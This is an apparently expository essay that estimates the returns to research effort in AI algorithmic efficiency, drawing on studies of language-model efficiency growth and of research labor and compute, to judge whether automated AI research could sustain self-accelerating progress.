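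They use Bayesian estimation instead. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the unknowns before seeing the data. For each combination of values of the unknowns, the law gives the probability of the observed gain, given the growth in authors. Multiplying the prior by this probability yields the posterior, which gives more weight to combinations that make the observed gain likely.

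The prior for both λ and β is a half-Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²) for positive x. It has a median of 1 and a very long tail, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. Since r is λ divided by β, the implied prior for r also has a median of 1, with a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. Under this prior, r is equally likely to be above or below 1, and very little is ruled out.

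The data from computer vision narrow this range a great deal, because they make an r of 5 improbable. The number of authors in the field grew at a rate of 0.64, so an r of 5 implies that efficiency should eventually grow at 3.2 a year. The observed rate was 0.92. For r to be 5, the field must have had bad luck or still been far from its steady growth path.

| | Total gain in efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
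|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | about 10,000-fold | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 20-fold | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | about 1,400-fold | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 9-fold | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The intervals for r are narrowest, in relative terms, where efficiency rose most. The upper end is three times the lower end for computer vision and almost 13 times for linear programming. Efficiency in linear programming rose only ninefold, which is too small a gain for diminishing returns to show clearly, so many values of r fit the data.

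The individual exponents are uncertain even in computer vision, where the 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β. As with the US economy, the data provide some information about the ratio of the two exponents but almost none about whether researchers hinder each other's work.

The result also depends on the prior for how fast efficiency grew at the start. Erdil and colleagues chose this prior so that a field typically begins close to its steady growth rate, which is r times the growth rate of the number of authors. They justify this on the grounds that effort and efficiency have grown exponentially together in many fields. The simple ratio also assumes steady growth, so it is unsurprising that the median for computer vision, 1.44, almost equals the simple ratio of 1.45. The estimates for the other fields are all further below their simple ratios. Erdil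 and colleagues warn that the choice of starting rate matters a lot, because progress much slower than that rate tends to be treated partly as a sign of diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r.

A single observation can't show whether growth was steady. For Stockfish, where frequent data revealed a slowdown, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress in vision because their data were too sparse to support any other assumption, and they caution against concluding that the rate was constant. In linear programming, there is direct evidence of a slowdown over the longer run. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work which found that better algorithms made solvers about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001, but only nine times faster over the next two decades. If progress was still slowing during those two decades, the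 simple ratio of 1.51 is too high, and the true r could easily be below 1.

### How far the intervals can be trusted

Epoch AI writes in its summary that all four medians exceed 1 but that the finding is not statistically significant. This is fair for three of the fields, but the interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28, so under the model there is less than a 5 percent chance that r is below 1. Taken at face value, SAT solving is the only one of the four fields with good evidence that r exceeds 1.

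The calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the two-year doubling time as known. If SAT algorithms did improve as much as hardware, but hardware became only 20 times faster in 20 years, as it did for linear programming, then efficiency doubled every 4.6 years. The simple ratio then drops from 4.17 to 1.8, and an interval of the same relative width around 1.8 would extend well below 1.

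The same problem affects computer vision, where the published margin of error for the doubling time runs from 3.6 to 25 months. Across that range, the simple ratio varies from 0.5 to 3.7. This is much wider than the table's interval of 0.82 to 2.42, even after allowing for the table's use of a 90 percent interval instead of a 95 percent one. With Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months and the same growth in authors, the simple ratio is 0.8. In reinforcement learning, using C51 instead of DQN as the standard reduces the simple ratio from 1.66 to 1.0.

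So in three of the four fields, a defensible change to the efficiency figure alone changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. Erdil and colleagues accept that their intervals understate the uncertainty, because they can't test whether the model fits with only one data point. They still prefer the Bayesian method to the simple ratio, which depends on the same model and gives no interval. Epoch AI puts more weight on the Stockfish estimate of 0.825 than on any of these four, but considers it very plausible that r for software is above 1.

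### Training, samples and running time

The threshold of 1 concerns the compute needed to run AI systems, so even a precise r above 1 for vision or reinforcement learning would not show whether the threshold is met. The vision data measure the compute needed for training. A method that halves the compute needed to train a classifier does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. If the method works by training a larger network on fewer images, each classification may even take more compute. More efficient training would still help automated researchers, for instance by letting them run more experiments or train a better successor with the same machines, but these benefits do not let the same machines run more AI researchers at once.

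Sample efficiency is further removed, because developers can sometimes improve it by using more compute, for example by training on each frame more often. Dorner describes work in which this change cut the number of frames an existing system needed more than tenfold, and cites a case where compute per frame rose 32-fold. Together, a tenfold cut in frames and a 32-fold rise in compute per frame would make training take about three times as much compute. Most of the advances in his data needed far less additional compute than that, and the network behind the main Atari results stayed the same size. Even so, a system that becomes twice as sample efficient can need more, less or the same total compute. Sample efficiency is of practical value in areas such as robotics, where experience is slow and expensive to collect.

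The studies of SAT solvers and linear programming measure running efficiency, or how quickly a program solves a given problem on given hardware. However, these programs don't do research, so a faster SAT solver does not design the next one. An r from these fields applies to AI only if making solvers faster gets harder at about the same rate as making AI systems run more efficiently.

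## How fast language models have become more efficient

A language model predicts the next word of a text, and researchers score it by its loss, which falls as its predictions improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most later work starts from this estimate. Studies of newer models have found rates ranging from similar to several times faster, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as progress.

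### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis requires each model's loss on one of three standard text collections, publication date, size and amount of training text, and all four were available for about 231 models. The main analysis uses at most three models from any paper, which excludes about 50 of these.

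They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and of its training data, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for computer vision. Their preferred version starts from

L = a/N^p + b/D^q

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The fit determines a, b, p and q. To let methods improve over time, they replace N and D with effective quantities that grow every year even if the real ones stay the same:

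N_eff = N e^(nt) and D_eff = D e^(mt)

Here t is time in years, and n and m are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g_A = n + m.

Researchers can estimate the effect of scale by comparing models of different sizes from the same year, and the effect of better methods by comparing models of the same size from different years. Suppose a 2022 model reaches the same loss as a 2020 model while using half as many parameters and a quarter as much training text. The newer model used an eighth of the compute. In the fit, that factor of eight counts as two years of better methods, so compute efficiency doubled every eight months.

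Developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A doubling time of 8.4 months is a growth rate of 0.99, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which later papers usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, close to the preferred version's interval.

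The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. The fit underestimates progress if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, because it attributes part of their advantage to compute, and it overestimates progress if their methods are worse than average. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, reviews the evidence and concedes that the objection may be devastating, since the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. The review also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, recalculated with updated data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

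### A common scale for newer models

Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a year or two, so there is no long series of scores to study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. With this scale, they can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

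They then relate capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Finding k requires models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. In the data, only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families qualified, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. With k known, b can be calculated for any other model from its compute and capability.

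Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise through compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year (exp(0.297/0.168)), so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimate. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 give rates of five and four times a year, but LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to nine times a year.

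Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a regression to explain the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, by training compute, release period and developer. Their estimate therefore does not depend on a dozen models from one company, and they partly answer Whitfill's objection by estimating how good each major developer's methods are. For a given developer and score, a model from late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute than one from early 2023. The midpoints of the two release periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell about 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics benchmark, it fell 11-fold over the same period, or about 4.4-fold a year.

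Differences in efficiency between developers are much larger than the gain over time. Some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and even models from the same developer differ widely. The assumption that everyone has the same methods at the same time is therefore far from true, although Mertens and colleagues still find a rate of improvement not far above the 2024 estimate.

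### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is about catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after a model has first reached it. This rate bears on how soon a small company can match today's best model, which is a different question from how fast the best models will improve on fixed hardware. Scher works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

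Scher combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks into one score. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, he finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year according to the median line, and almost 60-fold according to a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment.

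The median is safer to use than the weighted average because the individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but nobody had made a tenfold breakthrough in between. Without Grok 3 and one other large model, the weighted average drops to 44-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold.

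Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thinks Scher's method overestimates catch-up because developers have increasingly tuned their models to do well on benchmarks and more test questions have ended up in training data. But he agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

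One reason catch-up can be so fast is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's review mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. But this does not produce anything better than BERT, and the 3 percent figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models they knew to be distilled from their main estimate in 2025. Scher objects that developers often don't disclose distillation, and that anyone catching up will use it if they can.

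In Mertens and colleagues' data, the first model to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, appeared by January 2023. By March 2025, when the data end, the least compute needed for that score had fallen 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. If these falls took the full 26 months, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year among major developers and 63 a year with small developers included, compared with 3.5 a year from the progress that all developers shared.

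Self-sustaining acceleration depends on frontier progress, because automated researchers would have to improve on the best existing system with the same hardware and would have no better system to copy. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. The slope k is an attempt to estimate this. The frontier rate is not necessarily the lower of the two. Scher points out that if extra compute adds little capability at the frontier, even a modest improvement in methods can replace a very large amount of compute.

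### Gains that grow with compute

The estimates above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Suppose instead that a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of three in small runs and a factor of 100 in large ones. Measured efficiency would then keep rising as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for this by training small models. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see how much more compute the model then needs. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 21.7.

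They then compared how the transformer and the LSTM improve with scale. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models and replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In contrast, undoing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

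Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the gains are as follows.

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | 3,360-fold | Mostly |

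A 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year. The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88 percent of the logarithm of the total. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, which is less than hardware improves in a decade under Moore's Law.

If a design saves compute in proportion to F^s, and training compute grows at the rate g_F, measured efficiency grows at s × g_F even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a series of ever larger transformers of one fixed type gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. This adds 0.49 to g_A and implies an s of about 0.35, so the saving grows roughly with the cube root of compute. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series shows no efficiency growth.

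If compute stopped growing, this part of g_A would disappear, however many researchers worked on algorithms. That is a serious problem for using historical rates to predict what automated research could do on fixed hardware. A related problem is that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances, according to a review by a University of Chicago team in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

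The size of the effect is uncertain, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's review cites a total above 20,000 from an earlier version of the work, but that figure also assumed nearly eight times as much compute. The current total of 3,360 is smaller by a factor of 6.5 than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024. Better data and many small improvements might account for the difference. But the 22,000-fold figure is also uncertain, because they observed no gain that large between any two models in their dataset.

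### Better data, post-training and reasoning

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI review that scale-dependent gains explain part of this discrepancy and better training data explains much of the rest. The review draws on Beren Millidge's argument that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

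Better text and better use of the same text both raise m in the 2024 formula, so it cannot be used to separate them. Direct evidence about text quality is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets. Its creators claim a tenfold gain for their own dataset, but most of the older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another. The comparison does not establish how much developers gain from text written by models. Better data is real progress, but a count of AI researchers may leave out the people who write and check it, so a rate that includes their work could make the researchers look more productive than they are.

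Post-training follows the main phase of training and teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. The 2024 estimate is based on loss after the main phase, so it excludes post-training. The later studies use benchmark scores, which post-training raises, but their data mostly omit the compute it uses. Scher thinks this compute can be ignored because it is below 10 percent of main-phase compute for the vast majority of his models, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

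Reasoning models raise a bigger difficulty, because part of their improvement comes from using more compute each time they run. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's review, the first ones gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as a model would from about ten times the training compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency a year. But the newer model costs more to use because its answers are much longer, so it may be no improvement for running many automated researchers on fixed hardware.

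Prices give some evidence of how much more efficient models have become to run. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Scher cites, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. For open models alone, whose prices depend less on changes in competition, the fall was about threefold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices. This is much slower than the catch-up rates for training.

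### How averages hide a speed-up

The average rate of progress since 2012 may differ from the current rate. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the rate in their 2024 data by comparing doubling times before and after various dates. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but they found little difference around the other dates. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one, and their data ended before the first reasoning models.

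The *Rosetta Stone* data suggest a more recent acceleration. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The acceleration may not be real, because the test used to find it also detected one in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

If the change is real, efficiency sped up far more than capability did. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With a k of 0.168, that growth raises capability by 0.27 units a year. Better methods account for the remaining 0.08 units a year before April 2024 and 0.42 afterwards. Dividing these figures by k and exponentiating gives efficiency growth of about 1.6-fold a year before the change and 12-fold after it. This calculation is rough, since compute may not have grown steadily and some of the later gains came from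 longer reasoning, but it shows that an average of sixfold could be far from the actual rate in both periods.

A rate of efficiency progress measured in one period is therefore a poor match for research effort measured in another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that knowing the rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI, cites estimates of the rate ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

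For 2012 to 2023, a g_A of about 1 has the best support, although some of that growth depended on rising compute. The 700-fold saving since 2019 in reaching GPT-2's level works out to a similar rate, 0.94 a year. For frontier models since 2023, a value between 1.2 and 2.3 seems more likely. The lower end is Mertens and colleagues' estimate, and the upper end is Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review, which is tenfold a year including post-training. The higher rates from MIRI describe catching up to the frontier.

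| Estimate | Years | What became more efficient | Factor per year | g_A | Range of g_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Main phase of training | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training, rebuilt from known innovations | 2.1 | 0.74 | not given |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Training, progress shared by all developers | 3.5 | 1.2 | not given |
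| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | to 2025 | Training, most capable models | 6 | 1.8 | 0–3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | recent | Training, including post-training | 10 | 2.3 | 0.7–3.9 |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Training, catching up | 16 | 2.8 | not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Training, catching up | 57 | 4.0 | not given |
| MIRI, overall view | recent | Training, catching up | 20 | 3.0 | 0.7–5.3 |
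| Gundlach and colleagues' price study, cited by Scher | recent | Running a model | 3 | 1.1 | not given |

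## Research effort on language models: papers, then OpenAI's staff and compute

Estimating r for language models requires the growth rate of research effort as well as that of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a newsletter article from November 2025. Using published papers gives an r of almost 2, while using OpenAI's staff and computing budget gives just under 1. If the compute for experiments then stays fixed, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration, the OpenAI figure falls to about 0.3.

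Both calculations assume that efficiency triples each year (g_A = 1.1), which is a rounded version of the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The difference between the two results therefore comes from how Ho and Whitfill measure effort.

### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill count papers using OpenAlex, the database that Erdil and colleagues used to count authors. They include only papers labeled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They then apply Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian method, because they too have only an average rate of progress.

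In a comparison of published estimates, Tadepalli reports a median r of 1.89 for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Under the model, there is less than a 5 percent chance that r is below 1. For computer vision, the same calculation gives a median of 1.26 and an interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

Erdil and colleagues estimated 1.44 for vision by counting authors. If counting authors rather than papers explains the difference, the number of vision papers grew about 14 percent faster than the number of authors, which would happen if the average author published more each year.

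If the median for language is close to the simple ratio, as it was for vision, the number of papers on language grew at a rate of about 0.58 a year, doubling every 14 months. Uncertainty about efficiency alone is enough to produce an interval for r as wide as the published one. The 2024 study's 95 percent interval for g_A runs from 0.58 to 1.85, and dividing both ends by 0.58 gives values of r from 1.0 to 3.2.

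Ho and Whitfill have little faith in the separate exponents. They point out that earlier estimates of this kind put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They call this unrealistic and attribute it to a lack of data, but hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable.

### What a paper count misses

Counting papers instead of authors gives more weight to productive researchers, who write more papers. This partly answers the objection Guzey and colleagues raised about chips, that a headcount ignores talent. But the count doesn't measure a paper's value, so the paper that introduced the transformer counts as much as one that uses an existing model to sort customer reviews.

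Most papers on language processing probably do nothing to make frontier models more efficient. This does not bias r if the share of useful papers stays constant, because r depends only on growth rates and useful papers then grow as fast as all papers. But if the share fell from one in ten to one in twenty over the 11 years of the efficiency data, useful papers grew at 0.52 a year instead of 0.58, and r is 2.1. A fall in the quality of the average researcher or paper has the same effect.

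Unpublished company research has the opposite effect if it has become more common. If papers covered all the relevant work at the start of the period but only half of it at the end, effort grew at 0.65 a year and r is 1.7. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that a count of papers does not directly measure the work of the many people in AI research who spend their time training models. The "deep learning" label also inflates the growth of the count, as it did in vision.

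The objection they stress most is spillover from other fields. Transformers use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. This idea draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, since many have nothing to do with language models.

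Whether spillovers make r too high or too low depends on how fast the other field grew. The vision estimate of 1.26 implies that vision papers grew at about 0.73 a year, faster than papers on language. If half the relevant effort came from vision, total effort grew at about 0.66 a year, and r for language models is 1.7 instead of 1.9. If the borrowed ideas came mostly from older, slower-growing fields such as statistics, counting them would raise r.

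### Company staff as a measure of labor

Frontier models come from a few companies whose workforces have grown much faster than the number of papers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, a log growth rate of 0.85. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 140 percent a year for AI companies since late 2022, a log growth rate of 0.88. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of twofold to threefold growth a year, one for all staff at frontier companies in 2023–2025 and one for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022–2024.

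The table divides the same g_A of 1.1 by each measure. The vision and reinforcement learning author counts, which come from Erdil and colleagues, are only for comparison because they cover fields other than language models.

| Measure of labor | Period | Growth rate | r if g_A is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Papers, language and deep learning (implied by r) | 2012–2023 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
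| Authors, computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Frontier company staff, low estimate | 2023–2025 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI staff | 2022–2025 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| AI company staff | since late 2022 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Frontier company staff, high estimate | 2023–2025 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

With efficiency growth held constant, r ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 depending on the labor measure. No row has an r below 1, but compute isn't counted separately in any of them.

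Cunningham and colleagues point out that company headcounts include people who are not researchers. After releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI also needed staff to sell and support a mass-market product. If researchers made up half of its staff at the start of a three-year period and a quarter at the end, the number of researchers grew at 0.62 a year instead of 0.85, and r is 1.8 instead of 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, which would resolve this problem.

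A company's growth can also overstate the growth of its field, as Intel's did for semiconductors. When OpenAI hires a language model researcher from a university or Google, its headcount rises, but the number of people in the field does not.

The staff figures and the efficiency rate also cover different periods. The efficiency rate of 1.1 is for 2012 to 2023, while most of the staff figures are for the years after 2022. The paper count is better in this respect because it can cover the same years as the efficiency data.

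### Adding compute to the measure

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and OpenAI's supply of computers grew even faster than its staff. Ho and Whitfill's second estimate therefore defines research effort as F(L, K), a function of research labor L and the compute K used for experiments. The elasticity ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1 percent and labor stays the same. If a 1 percent increase in both inputs raises effort by 1 percent, the elasticity for labor must be 1 − ε.

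The growth rate of effort is then a weighted average of the two growth rates:

g_I = ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L

Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency has grown at a steady rate, so r is again the ratio of two growth rates:

r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

They use the following values for the period after the release of ChatGPT.

| | Growth rate | Factor per year | Weight in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
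| OpenAI's compute (g_K) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI's staff (g_L) | 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| Combined research effort (g_I) | 1.15 | 3.2 | |
| Efficiency of language models (g_A) | 1.1 | 3.0 | |

Efficiency grew slightly slower than effort, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. Counting compute brings the estimate below the threshold of 1 because compute grew faster than staff.

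The uncertainty about staff matters much less when compute has two thirds of the weight. If staff only doubled each year, r is 1.00, and if it tripled, r is 0.89. Dividing by staff alone gave 1.6 and 1.0 in the same two cases.

The growth of compute matters more, and it is estimated from OpenAI's annual spending. Compute grows faster than spending because a dollar buys more computation every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending, though they know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research. If the price of computation fell by 25 percent a year, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of about 1.6 instead of 1.3, and r drops to 0.82.

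Research compute may also have grown more slowly than spending suggests, if a rising share of OpenAI's chips served customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a rate of 1.2. If research compute grew at that rate, r would be 1.02. The estimate of 0.96 is therefore too close to the threshold of 1 to tell which side r is on.

The two halves of the ratio are also mismatched, because the effort is OpenAI's but the efficiency rate comes from models by many developers. Developers differ widely in efficiency, so OpenAI's own methods may have improved much faster or more slowly than the average.

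### If progress was speeding up

The formula requires efficiency to grow steadily, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this quite weak. They mention that reasoning models may have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a possible 90 percent acceleration in model capabilities in April 2024, in the middle of the OpenAI period. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete shows a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

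An acceleration would make the estimate too low. If the growth rate of efficiency rises at a proportional rate a, then λg_I − βg_A equals a instead of zero, and

r = g_A/g_I + a/(β g_I)

If efficiency growth, and not just capability growth, rose by 90 percent over three years, then a is about 0.21. With β at 1, this adds 0.19 to r and brings it to about 1.1. This adjustment may be too large, because the 2024 acceleration may not be real and part of the rise in capability came from compute.

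### Spending shares as elasticities

Ho and Whitfill infer ε from how OpenAI divides its research budget between compute and people. Nobody has measured ε directly. To do so, a company would have to randomly vary its researchers' compute and observe how much more or less they discover.

A company with a $100 million budget might spend $67 million on compute and $33 million on staff. If that is the best split, the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount of research, because otherwise the company could get more research by moving money from one to the other. One percent more compute costs $670,000 and one percent more staff costs $330,000, so the extra compute must add about twice as much research. Since the two increases in research have to add up to 1 percent, the elasticities are 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, the same as the spending shares.

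Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. A company that minimizes its costs buys each input until the input's price is proportional to the extra research that one more unit yields. Each input's share of total spending then equals its elasticity. They also explain why assuming that doubling every input doubles effort is harmless. Effort has no natural unit, so if doubling every input produces less than twice as much progress, λ can account for the difference.

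The assumption that companies choose their inputs freely and well is harder to defend. A company that can't get as many chips as it wants has too little compute, so compute's share of spending understates how much compute matters. Labor's share of spending can also be lower than its elasticity. If OpenAI can only attract more researchers by raising everyone's salary, each new researcher costs more than their own salary. Ho and Whitfill avoid this complication by assuming competitive markets. Cunningham and colleagues add that even when a company chooses badly, its spending shows what it believes about the value of each input.

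The compute share of 0.67 is an average of two guesses. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes the compute share 59 percent. When Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, and include pay in stock and a broader set of research costs, they get about 75 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which fits the average well.

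The exact share has little effect on the first step of the calculation. A share of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives an r of 0.93.

### Holding compute fixed

An r of 0.96 describes years in which staff and compute both grew. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to happen on fixed hardware, with no more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill work out the consequences with a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

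F = L^(1−ε) K^ε

In this formula, adding labor always increases effort, but less than proportionally when K is fixed. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies effort by 2^0.33, an increase of 26 percent. The formula assumes an intermediate degree of substitution between labor and compute. If neither can replace the other beyond some point, fixed compute eventually stops effort from growing, and no value of r can produce an acceleration.

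Once AI systems do all the research, L is proportional to A. Putting this into the Jones law with K fixed gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if (1 − ε)λ exceeds β, or equivalently, if (1 − ε)r exceeds 1. With ε at 0.67 and r at 0.96, (1 − ε)r is 0.32.

If λ is 1, the correction makes a large difference. An r of 0.96 implies a β of about 1.05. Without the correction, each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate by 3 percent, so progress would stay almost exponential for a long time. With it, the reduction is 39 percent.

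Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. The 0.96 already includes any gain OpenAI's researchers got from this, because the compute needed per experiment was also falling between 2022 and 2025. If it falls exactly as fast as efficiency rises, A × K replaces K in the formula. The measured ratio is then λ/(β − ελ), and acceleration requires λ to exceed β. This is equivalent to the measured ratio times 1 − ε exceeding 1, so the corrected figure is still 0.32. It would be higher only if automated research reduced the compute needed per experiment faster than past research did.

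The corrected r is 0.40 if the compute share is 0.59, but only 0.23 if the share is 0.75.

Ho and Whitfill also apply the correction to their other estimates, which brings all the central values below 1. The estimate from counting papers falls from 1.89 to 0.62, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.06. This calculation is rougher than the one for OpenAI, because it applies the 2024 budget of one very large company to a whole field since 2012. University researchers probably spent a smaller share of their money on compute, so the correction for them would be smaller.

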